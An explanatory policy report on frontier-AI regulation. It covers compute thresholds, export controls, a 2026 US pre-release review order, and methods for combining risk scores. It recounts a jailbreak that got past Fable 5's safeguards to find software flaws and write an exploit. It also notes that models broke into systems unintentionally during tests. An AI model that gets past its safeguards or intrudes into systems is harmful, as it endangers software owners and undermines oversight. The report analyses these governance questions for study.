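| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act, as amended |
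|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁵ | More than 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁶ |
| Added condition | None, but the developer can argue for an exception | Revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties | Revenue above $500 million for the fullest duties |
| Main duties | Test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | Similar to California's, but report incidents within 72 hours |
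| Largest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Neither California nor New York bans a model for crossing the compute threshold. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Compute determined only which models the ban covered. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and removed the ban.

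The revenue condition spares small companies, but a company's revenue has little to do with how dangerous its models are. Bommasani and colleagues had warned against relying on ordinary measures of company size, because small developers such as DeepSeek can build influential and potentially risky models. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but has almost no revenue could train a frontier model in California without having to publish a safety framework. It would still have to publish a report on the model and disclose critical incidents.

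### Export rules for chips and model weights

US export rules divide advanced AI hardware into two main categories, 3A090 for chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. They score a chip in two ways:

- **Total processing performance** is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800.
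- **Performance density** is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. For an H100 it is about 19.

The strictest category covers chips that score at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of 5.92 or more. The density test stops manufacturers from avoiding the limit by selling the same technology in several smaller chips.

Nvidia has repeatedly designed chips to stay under these limits. The first version of the rule in 2022 covered only chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second, so Nvidia sold versions with slower connections in China. The Commerce Department removed that condition in 2023. Nvidia then offered the H20, which scores about 2,370, just below the 2,400 at which a second category begins. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20 anyway because of its fast memory and connections, which the score does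 not measure.

In January 2026 the department began to consider some sales to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. The chips must score below 21,000 and have memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, which has the same processing score as the H100, meets both limits. A chip can therefore score more than three times the strictest limit and still get a licence, so the score determines who must apply more than who gets the chips.

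The controls also depend on who uses the chips and how, which the score cannot establish. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the rules themselves provide no way to check how buyers use chips after a sale, detect resale through other countries, or stop restricted buyers from renting similar computing power online.

The US government briefly planned to control models in the same way. In January 2025 the Commerce Department published the AI Diffusion Framework, which would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It exempted models whose weights were already public, as well as closed models less powerful than the best public ones. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the department announced that it would rescind the framework and not enforce it. When the government restricted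 foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it named the two models instead of setting a compute threshold.

### What happened to the supercomputer threshold

The United States and its allies had already tried to control computer exports with a theoretical speed score. From 1991 they used Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). CTP adjusted a processor's peak speed for the length of the numbers it processed, counting a 64-bit operation in full and a 32-bit operation as two-thirds. It did not measure how fast the computer ran real programs.

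In a 1995 Stanford study, *Building on the Basics*, Seymour Goodman, Peter Wolcott and Grey Burkhart proposed a test for thresholds based on computing power. A threshold works only if important military or security uses need machines above it, and if governments can still control those machines. The most powerful computer that governments can no longer control therefore sets the lowest sensible threshold. If every important use is possible with a less powerful computer, no threshold will work.

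According to a 1998 review by Congress's General Accounting Office, the study concluded that exports of machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS could already not be controlled, and that the same would be true of machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS by 1997. It found many US national security uses at around 7,000 MTOPS and at 10,000 or more, which left a narrow range for a threshold. From 1996 the government required licences to export machines above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia, and machines above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers there. The reviewers criticised the study for offering little evidence that the weaker machines were uncontrollable.

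Ordinary computers soon reached the export limits. In 1999 Apple advertised its new Power Mac G4 as a supercomputer because export rules restricted it. By 2002 the government had raised the limit for those countries to 190,000 MTOPS, 95 times the 1996 limit for military buyers, which is equivalent to doubling it every 11 months. Raising the limit did not prevent buyers from connecting many unrestricted machines into a powerful cluster.

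In 2006 the United States replaced CTP with Adjusted Peak Performance. The new score counted only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or longer, and gave vector processors, which were more common in specialised supercomputers, three times the weight of ordinary ones. It identified specialised machines better than CTP did, but it was still a theoretical speed.

### Whether dangerous abilities need compute above the line

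Part of applying Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's test to AI is checking whether the abilities that worry governments require training compute above the threshold. At any one time they often do, because the most capable models tend to come from the companies with the largest computing budgets. But a fixed threshold works only if this stays true for years.

Better training methods make it unlikely that a fixed compute threshold will keep marking the same level of ability. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute a language model needs to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024. Five months after its release, DeepSeek-V3, trained with less than a tenth as much compute, beat it on most of the benchmarks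 DeepSeek reported. The EU presumes that Llama 3.1 405B is among the most advanced models, but not DeepSeek-V3, because only Llama's training compute exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

A model can also gain ability from computing done at the time of use. Extended reasoning more than doubled Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on mock mathematics problems without any extra training compute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests, with illustrative numbers, that an ability that would take 10²⁶ FLOP to train into a model that answers in one pass might take only 10²⁴ if the model can make repeated attempts or reason at length. The EU threshold and the earlier US reporting rules do not count computing done at the time of use.

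Further training by other companies creates a similar gap. Under the Commission's guidance, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, the company could use up to about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP without taking on those duties. Training the model in a specialised skill such as hacking might take far less.

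Compute is a particularly poor way to compare models in different fields. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the European Commission could designate ESM3, a biology model, even though it was trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 addressed this problem by setting a separate reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences at 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of its general threshold. ESM3 exceeded that lower threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

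### Whether governments can control what is above it

Export controls on advanced chips are still mostly workable. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a supply chain that depends on very few companies at its narrowest points. ASML alone makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the high-speed memory. The ordinary processors that eventually undermined supercomputer controls never had such a bottleneck.

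Chips already sold are harder to control. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, of which hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At the speed in the Commission's hardware example, 10,000 H100s would reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU threshold, in 24 days and 10²⁶ in about eight months. A group could therefore train a model above the EU threshold in a facility near the limit of satellite detection. A higher threshold would be easier to enforce but would miss more models.

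Model weights are much harder to control than chips, and an export rule can do almost nothing once a developer has published them. The abandoned 2025 framework so exempted closed models weaker than the best public ones, which is close to the lower limit that Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart proposed. But that limit rises whenever someone publishes a better model. Controlling the export of weights therefore makes sense only for abilities that no public model has, and officials would need capability tests to identify them.

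The EU and state laws need less control than an export rule because a developer that sells its model openly is easy to find, but they still need accurate figures. Ansari notes in a hardware study that the EU and the earlier US rules relied on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. Bommasani and colleagues warn that when companies decide for themselves whether a rule covers them, many may decide that it does not, as happened with an earlier AI rule in New York.

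Better checks are possible. Cloud companies already record chip time for billing, and in one set of tests software identified AI training from power and network use with 95% accuracy. Nobody has shown that this works against someone trying to hide the training, and it would not cover a developer's own data centre unless the developer cooperated. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Until then, a regulator could require both the formula estimate and the hardware estimate and investigate when they differ. Erben and colleagues list such cross-checks and whistleblower protection as possible methods.

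### Compute as a first screen

Supporters of compute thresholds accept many of these objections. Heim (2024), in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, treats a threshold as a trigger for closer examination, not as the only basis for deciding what rules apply. According to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the best option for now. This defence is reasonable when compute is used only as a screen to find the models worth examining.

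A screen is useful only if it selects a manageable number of models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's computing-power threshold by the end of 2028. If the threshold instead covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, their central forecast was only 14 to 16 new models a year. A moving threshold would keep regulators' attention on the frontier, but it would also release older models from scrutiny when a competitor built something bigger, even though the older models would be no less dangerous.

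Raising the EU threshold to 10²⁶, which Ansari says Erben and colleagues recommend, would spare many ordinary models but still miss efficient or specialised models that are already below the line. The case for a higher threshold is much stronger if regulators have another way to find those models.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that policymakers should not use training compute alone, and that if they use it at all, it may work best as an initial filter that takes little effort to apply. They recommend matching the measure to the purpose of the law. A law against misuse could use tests of dangerous skills, and a law about widespread disruption could use the number of people who depend on a model. They acknowledge that officials do not yet know which tests to trust, and that developers of open models often cannot tell how many people use their models.

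The EU's law comes closest to this advice, because the Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk on other evidence. But the Commission may not use this power much. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports, from an internal note, that the Commission prioritized reviewing the compute threshold in 2026 and gave less priority to the criteria for systemic risk. California and New York have no comparable power. California's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. If a biology model like ESM3 turned out to be dangerous, the Commission could impose safety duties on its developer under the existing law, but California would have to amend its law first.

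## The United States government's review of frontier models in 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI developers to show their most capable models to the government before release. The order sorts models by a secret test of hacking ability, whereas the laws in Europe, California and New York sort them by training compute. On 12 June the government used export control, a much older power, to cut off access to two models already in use.

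### What Executive Order 14409 says

The Federal Register published the order in full as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up the review and put three agencies in charge: the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. They had to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for hacking ability and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered after consulting other officials.

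The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer can do three things:

1. Ask the government whether a model it is developing counts as a covered frontier model.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. Work with the government to choose the trusted partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

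In the text, the 30 days come before release to the trusted partners. News reports often describe them as coming before public release, which may be considerably later.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, a draft that Trump declined to sign in May would have given the government 90 days of access, and an early draft would have made the review mandatory. Under the final order, nothing in Section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. This clause limits only Section 3 and leaves the government's other powers, including export controls, unchanged.

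On paper, the order uses the score to screen models, not to ban them. The score covers only hacking, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that developers may decline to take part, that officials may define covered models too narrowly, and that the review may be too short to find the risks. In thirty days, the government can test a model and its safeguards, but it cannot learn what attackers would do with the model after release.

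Before the order, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had run more than 40 evaluations and had agreements with five developers, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The order added a classified threshold, gave the NSA the leading role and let the government help choose who gets a model first.

### The directive of 12 June

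Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, Anthropic received a letter requiring US permission before any foreign national could use either model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The requirement covered foreign nationals inside the United States, so an American company could have violated it by letting a foreign employee use a program that sent requests to Fable 5.

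The directive took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it blocked Americans too.

The letter did not detail the security concern. In its statement that evening, Anthropic said that it had received only verbal evidence and understood the problem to be a jailbreak of Fable 5. The government had learned of a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around some of the model's safeguards and used it to identify flaws in software. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that the government believed the technique gave Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic denied.

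Amazon's finding was about Fable 5's safeguards, which the government had helped test in the weeks before release. It did not show that the underlying model was more capable than anyone had thought. If the finding was alarming, it was a reason to suspend Fable 5, but a much weaker reason to suspend Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to begin with and was available only to a small number of vetted partners. Officials may have decided that foreigners should not have the underlying model in any form, but they did not say so in the letter.

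The restriction by nationality is also poorly suited to the alleged danger, because an American criminal could use a jailbreak as easily as a foreign criminal could. It matches the government's legal power more closely, since export law governs what reaches foreigners. Ghaffary and Eastland note in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the order raised legal questions about whether export controls can regulate access to AI models.

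### Whether it mattered that other models could do the same

Anthropic's main defence was that the jailbreak gave users nothing they could not get elsewhere. It tested other models on the same tasks and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit that had been demonstrated.

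This argument about marginal risk is strong for the tasks in Amazon's report, since an attacker who wanted to do only those things had no reason to use Fable 5. But the tasks that researchers happen to try after getting past a safeguard may not be the most dangerous ones they could have done. Even if other tools can do the tasks they tried, the developer still needs to know whether the same method would have worked for more dangerous ones.

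Anthropic has a reasonable answer to this. It deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so a technique can get a request past them without reaching anything dangerous. The company says Amazon's technique did only this and exposed no ability specific to Mythos. That claim matters more than the comparison with other models, and the comparison cannot prove it. To test it, someone would have to try the technique on tasks that only a model as strong as Mythos can do.

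Independent evidence was mixed. The UK AI Security Institute, using its own methods, had sometimes got Fable 5 to carry out several steps of an attack, so some bypasses went beyond routine work. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the directive and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is part of the department that issued the directive, so if Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that had prompted the suspension.

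Anthropic also argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer can prevent every jailbreak. This is a good objection to a rule that any jailbreak justifies a recall. But the government never stated its rule, so it could reply that this case was different without having to explain how.

### How access returned

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often. On 26 June the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 went back on general sale the next day.

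Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". That resembles licensing, yet an order issued four weeks earlier had disclaimed any power to license models under its review. According to Ghaffary and Eastland, Lutnick wrote in a letter to Anthropic that the company had pledged to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on protocols for future models. Access returned after Anthropic changed a safeguard and made these promises about its future conduct. The underlying model stayed the same, so the decision probably did not depend on a capability score.

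Anthropic and several other companies, including Amazon, then began to draft a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The proposal scores four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily others could find it

A scale like this would have helped in June, because the government and the company could at least have argued about the same quantities. Amazon's finding would probably have scored low on the first criterion. But that criterion becomes more permissive as public models improve, so a jailbreak that looks serious this year could look minor next year, even if it enables the same attack. Governments would also need to know the absolute level of danger.

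### GPT-5.6 and the comparison with Mythos

While Anthropic's models were suspended, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. The White House asked the company to release it first to a small group of partners. *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release* (Gold) cites a person familiar with the talks as saying that both OpenAI and the administration considered the model "on par" with Mythos. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government was approving access one customer at a time. TechCentral reported that Altman publicly called extensive safety testing a reasonable idea but objected to "the government picking the customers".

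OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) gives some support for the comparison. Sol, the strongest version of GPT‑5.6, was competitive with Mythos Preview on the hacking test ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text. In trials against the browsers Chromium and Firefox, it found flaws and some parts of an attack but did not build a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below its "Critical" level, and added that benchmark thresholds cannot capture every way people may use a model or combine it with other tools.

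"On par with Mythos" is therefore a loose description. Mythos Preview was the April model, and Anthropic had since released the stronger Mythos 5. Models that score the same on one benchmark can also differ greatly in other ways. OpenAI's browser trials differed from Anthropic's Firefox test, so they do not settle whether the models are on par.

| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
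| Hacking ability | Same underlying model as Mythos 5 | Above Mythos Preview | Competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench |
| Safeguards against hacking | Extensive | Fewer | Extensive |
| Access in late June | Nobody | Some US organisations, from 26 June | Approved partners |
| Access in mid-July | Public | Some US organisations | Public |

If Sol and Mythos Preview really were equally good at hacking, an official could reasonably conclude that Sol deserved an equally careful examination and that the theft of its weights would be about as serious. But the two would not necessarily need the same restrictions. OpenAI had built filters, account monitoring and other protections around Sol, so the right comparison was with Fable 5, not the less protected Mythos 5. By mid-July the government's decisions more or less matched this reasoning. Sol and Fable 5 were both public, and according to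 Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026), a Reuters report, Mythos was still available only to some trusted US organisations.

The two disputes also show that equal capability can be a reason to release a model or to restrict it, depending on who already has access to the model it is compared with. Anthropic compared what the jailbroken Fable 5 had done with what public models could do, and argued that its model added little danger. The White House reportedly compared GPT-5.6 with a model that the public could not use. If GPT-5.6 matched that model, a general release could add a lot of danger. The comparison also changes over time. Once Fable 5 was back on sale, a jailbreak of Sol could be compared with a much stronger public model.

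OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the limited preview began. Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public* reports that CAISI ran the extra tests and that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. The NSA-led process did not exist yet, so the government had restricted access to a model based on an informal comparison before it had set a threshold.

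### A finished framework that nobody has published

A White House official confirmed in early August that the voluntary framework was ready but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the administration would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it. Semafor reports that officials had discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic and did not plan to publish it.

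Semafor also mentions a Politico report that the reviews would cover only US developers' top products and exempt cheaper ones. If so, no test would stop attackers from using a capable foreign model that its developer never submitted. Later in August, the NSA's deputy director described a much wider goal, access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*).

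OpenAI said that it had submitted Astra, which it had rated "Critical" for hacking on its own scale, for government review, and Altman called the process "productive". But CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results, or even disclose that a review took place. An outsider therefore cannot tell whether a restricted release reflects the government's findings or the developer's own caution. The government's results for Astra would be especially useful because people could compare them with OpenAI's published assessment.

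### The case for secrecy

Some secrecy is easy to defend. Hickok (2026) criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. Secret questions also stay useful for longer because their answers cannot easily leak into training data, which OpenAI feared had happened with ExploitBench.

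Semafor's commentary goes further, arguing that the science is too young for anyone to certify a model as safe and that the reviews mainly give the government a head start on new capabilities. A head start could be valuable for both attack and defence, and officials would want to keep it private. This may well be what the NSA gets from the reviews. But if they mostly serve intelligence purposes, a completed review should reassure the public less.

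These are reasons to hide the test questions, the results on particular weaknesses and perhaps the exact passing score, but they are much weaker reasons to hide what kind of ability triggers a review, how long a review can last or how many models the government has examined. A hostile state would learn very little about American defences if the government said it reviews models that can break into well-protected software without human help.

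Secrecy also hurts the quality of the test itself. Outsiders could check EPSS scores for software flaws against records of attacks, but nobody outside the government can check the classified benchmark this way. If the benchmark were badly designed, or unrelated to how much a model helps attackers, only the people who built it could notice.

### Who sets the line and who applies it

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA's director both set the standard and decide whether a model meets it. Outside experts then cannot catch a mistake in either the standard or the decision. If the NSA were worried about a particular model, it could also unintentionally lower the threshold until the model was covered, and nobody outside would see the change. Anthropic changed the wording of its biological threshold when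 its models were close to it, but it did so in public, so others could object.

The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the models. These centres already have security clearances, secure buildings and experience with hacking tools, and because their outside work is limited, they do not depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. This arrangement would probably catch technical errors, but it would protect less against government pressure, because the centres work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, the agency whose judgement they would be checking.

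The choice of trusted partners has even less structure, since the order contains no criteria for it (Mondaq, *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*). Roughly 100 organisations have approved access, according to De Mooy (2026) in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*. Early access is valuable because a bank that can search its software with the best model has an advantage over one that can't. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told a reporter that officials could use the choice against companies in conflict with the administration. His worry was plausible because Anthropic was already suing the Pentagon for labelling it a supply-chain risk, but no public evidence shows that the dispute influenced the directive.

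The Federation wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria based on what an organisation does. This seems clearly right, because a hospital network or a power company could then argue that it qualifies, and publishing the criteria would reveal nothing about the benchmark.

### Publishing the trigger and keeping the tests secret

De Mooy proposes a compromise based on export law. For decades the government published limits on things such as encryption key length and computer speed, so that companies knew when the rules applied, but it kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, it could publish the capabilities that trigger a review, and perhaps a compute threshold as a first screen, but run the tests in secret.

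The analogy is imperfect because a company can count the bits in an encryption key but cannot be sure how its model will do on a test it has never seen. People could still argue about whether a model met a published description such as "can attack well-protected systems without human help." But with such a description, most developers would know that their models are far below the threshold, and a few would know to leave time for a review. If a developer's test results differed from the government's, cleared assessors could look at both.

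Developers are also less tempted to stop just short of a published threshold if it is a broad description that officials test in ways developers cannot predict. The better argument for secrecy is therefore a reason to withhold a numerical threshold, but not to withhold the trigger entirely.

De Mooy also asks for a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and explained why. The order's 30-day period has no defined start, grounds for extension or consequence when it ends. A deadline could force the release of a difficult model before testers had finished with it. But the scheme is voluntary, so a developer can in principle already release at any time, though it may hesitate after what happened to Fable 5. A written deadline would at least require the government to say when it was moving from advice to compulsion.

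The remaining proposals are a right to appeal, with a written explanation, and regular public statistics on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. There are so few frontier models that even a count might identify one, but reporting once a year would largely solve this.

### The accord of 29 September

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies agreed to four layers of control: monitoring of their models, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent board members to oversee it all.

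The accord is broader than the June order because it covers biological and chemical threats as well as hacking. It also asks companies to make sure their models do not break into systems unintentionally, which had happened during tests at several of them. It creates no legal duties, though Trump described it as morally binding. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes it as a move away from the government scrutiny promised in the June order and towards "self-policing". The order and the accord can still operate together, because the order concerns what a model can do before release and the accord concerns whether a company's controls work.

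On 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have their board committees review compliance by then.

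That leaves a month between hiring an auditor and having the minimum standards in place, so an auditor who starts in December may have no agreed standard to audit against. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names neither a common auditor nor a single testing method. Each company will choose its own, so two audits may not be comparable. An auditor who depends on a company for repeat business also has a reason to be lenient, which is the conflict of interest that the Federation's proposal tries to avoid. The auditors will report to a committee of the company's own board, so the public will see their findings only if the company or the government publishes them.

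## Rules for combining a capability score with other evidence

An auditor or official who reviews a frontier model usually has to make one decision from several test results. Suppose testers score a new model from 0 to 1 on four dangerous abilities. It gets 0.95 for cyberattacks, 0.30 for biology, 0.35 for autonomy and 0.20 for persuasion, and officials restrict any model whose overall score is above 0.60.

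| Rule | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Average, with equal weights | 0.45, so release | Low scores offset one severe danger |
| Highest danger level decides | 0.95, so restrict | One false alarm is enough to restrict |
| Score triggers further tests | Hold the model and examine its hacking ability | A danger that the first test misses never gets a closer look |

If officials averaged the scores, the model would pass even if it scored the maximum of 1.00 for cyberattacks, because the average would rise only to 0.46. Officials could give the cyberattack score more weight, but it would need almost half the total weight for the model to fail.

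### Why averages fail here

In an average, a high score on one measure can make up for low scores on others. The 2008 *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, a guide by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre to indices that compare countries, gives the example of a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four measures. Its average is the same as that of a country that scores 6 on all four, although life in the two would be very different. People tend to choose weights to express importance, but in an average the weights determine how large a gain on one measure makes up for a loss on another. With equal weights, a model whose hacking score rises by 0.30 and whose persuasion score falls by 0.30 counts as no more dangerous than before, a trade few officials would accept if asked directly.

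The handbook's partial remedy is the geometric mean, which multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root. The uneven country then gets 2.14 and the even one still gets 6. But the geometric mean penalises low scores, and on a danger scale the high scores are the bad ones. The geometric mean of the model's danger scores is 0.38, even lower than their average, so the model passes. If officials first convert the scores to safety scores (0.05, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.80), the geometric mean is 0.37, equivalent to a danger of 0.63, and the model fails. The decision therefore depends on whether testers score danger or safety.

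When a gain in one quality should never make up for a loss in another, the handbook recommends methods that don't allow it to. The simplest is to restrict models based on their highest danger level. With the same limit, this restricts every model that averaging the danger levels would restrict, because an average cannot exceed its highest component.

The rule also produces more false alarms. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless model, and the errors are independent, four tests will flag 19% of harmless models and ten will flag 40%. The rule assumes that 0.60 means something similar on every scale, which is unlikely for hacking and persuasion, so each danger needs its own limit. It also misses dangers that come from a combination of abilities, as when a model is moderately good at both hacking and deceiving employees.

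Ziosi and colleagues say it is unsettled whether one unacceptable risk should make a whole model unacceptable. Some industries let a larger reduction in one risk offset an increase in another. That is reasonable when both risks are measured in the same unit, such as expected deaths. Ability scores have no such common unit, so the safer default for them is to let the highest risk level determine the model's overall level.

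Testing in sequence reduces false alarms but misses more dangerous models. If the first test catches 95% of dangerous models and the closer examination catches 90% of those, the two together catch about 86%. The rules also work well together. The highest score can be used to choose what testers examine next and to keep the model from the public until that examination settles the decision.

### Keeping knowledge, refusal and harm apart

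Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, argue against merging even the results for a single danger. They tested 12 commercial models on chemistry and biology and reported three things for each:

- **Knowledge** is the model's ability on 3,773 multiple-choice questions, estimated with item response theory.
- **Defence** is how well the model holds out, on a scale of 0 to 100, when an automated attacker presses it over five rounds of conversation.
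- **Harm** is a pair of numbers: how often the model gives no usable answer to a hazardous request, and how useful its answers would be to an attacker when it does comply.

Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost the same average knowledge, but their defence scores were 89.9 and 60.2. Multiplying how often a model answers by how dangerous its answers are gives a rough expected harm per request, which was 69.6 for GPT-3.5 and 69.0 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. GPT-3.5 answered everything with milder content, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro withheld 10.5% of answers but wrote more dangerous ones when it did answer. A regulator would want better refusals from GPT-3.5 and less dangerous content from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but could not tell this from the combined number.

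A filter can also lower a model's expected harm score without making the model less capable. Three Claude Opus models returned empty replies in 68% to 79% of conversation turns, probably because a filter outside the model removed the text. When the researchers counted empty replies as safe, Opus 4.5 had the lowest expected harm of all 12 models, at 58.3. Its score rose to 73.0 when they assumed that the missing replies were as harmful as the visible ones. The lower score fairly describes what customers receive, while the higher one is closer to what someone who stole the weights might get.

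Jin and colleagues say the three results must never be added together because their units differ. Other combinations are still possible, and they themselves multiply two of the numbers. Their AI grader scored answers 18 to 24 points higher than three human experts did, so the results are better for ranking models than for judging how dangerous any of them is.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a public index of 18 models that combines scores for four kinds of risk but also lets readers view them separately. Anthropic's models score 73.5 out of 100 overall, where higher is safer, but only 59.8 for harmful manipulation. Readers can also switch from each model's average to its worst answer on each test item, which lowers scores by 14 to 37 points.

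Part of that fall is probably chance. Each item comes in five altered versions, and a model that randomly gave a safe answer 80% of the time would average 80 but answer all five versions safely only 33% of the time. Worst-case scores should therefore be reported with repeated runs, to distinguish chance from a real weakness.

### Adding up harm instead of ability

Dangers can be added once they are in the same unit. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose expected harm for cyber and biological misuse:

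expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

They subtract the harm that would occur without AI and multiply the result by a factor for how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for ordinary public access through the developer's servers, less than 1 for vetted access, and possibly more than 1 for published weights, because users can copy and alter the model.

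Suppose there are 10,000 attacks a year, each success costs $1 million, and a model raises the chance of success from 2% to 3%. Public access to the model would then add $100 million of harm a year. Multiplying that by a factor of 0.05 for vetted access gives $5 million, and multiplying it by a factor of 2 for published weights gives $200 million.

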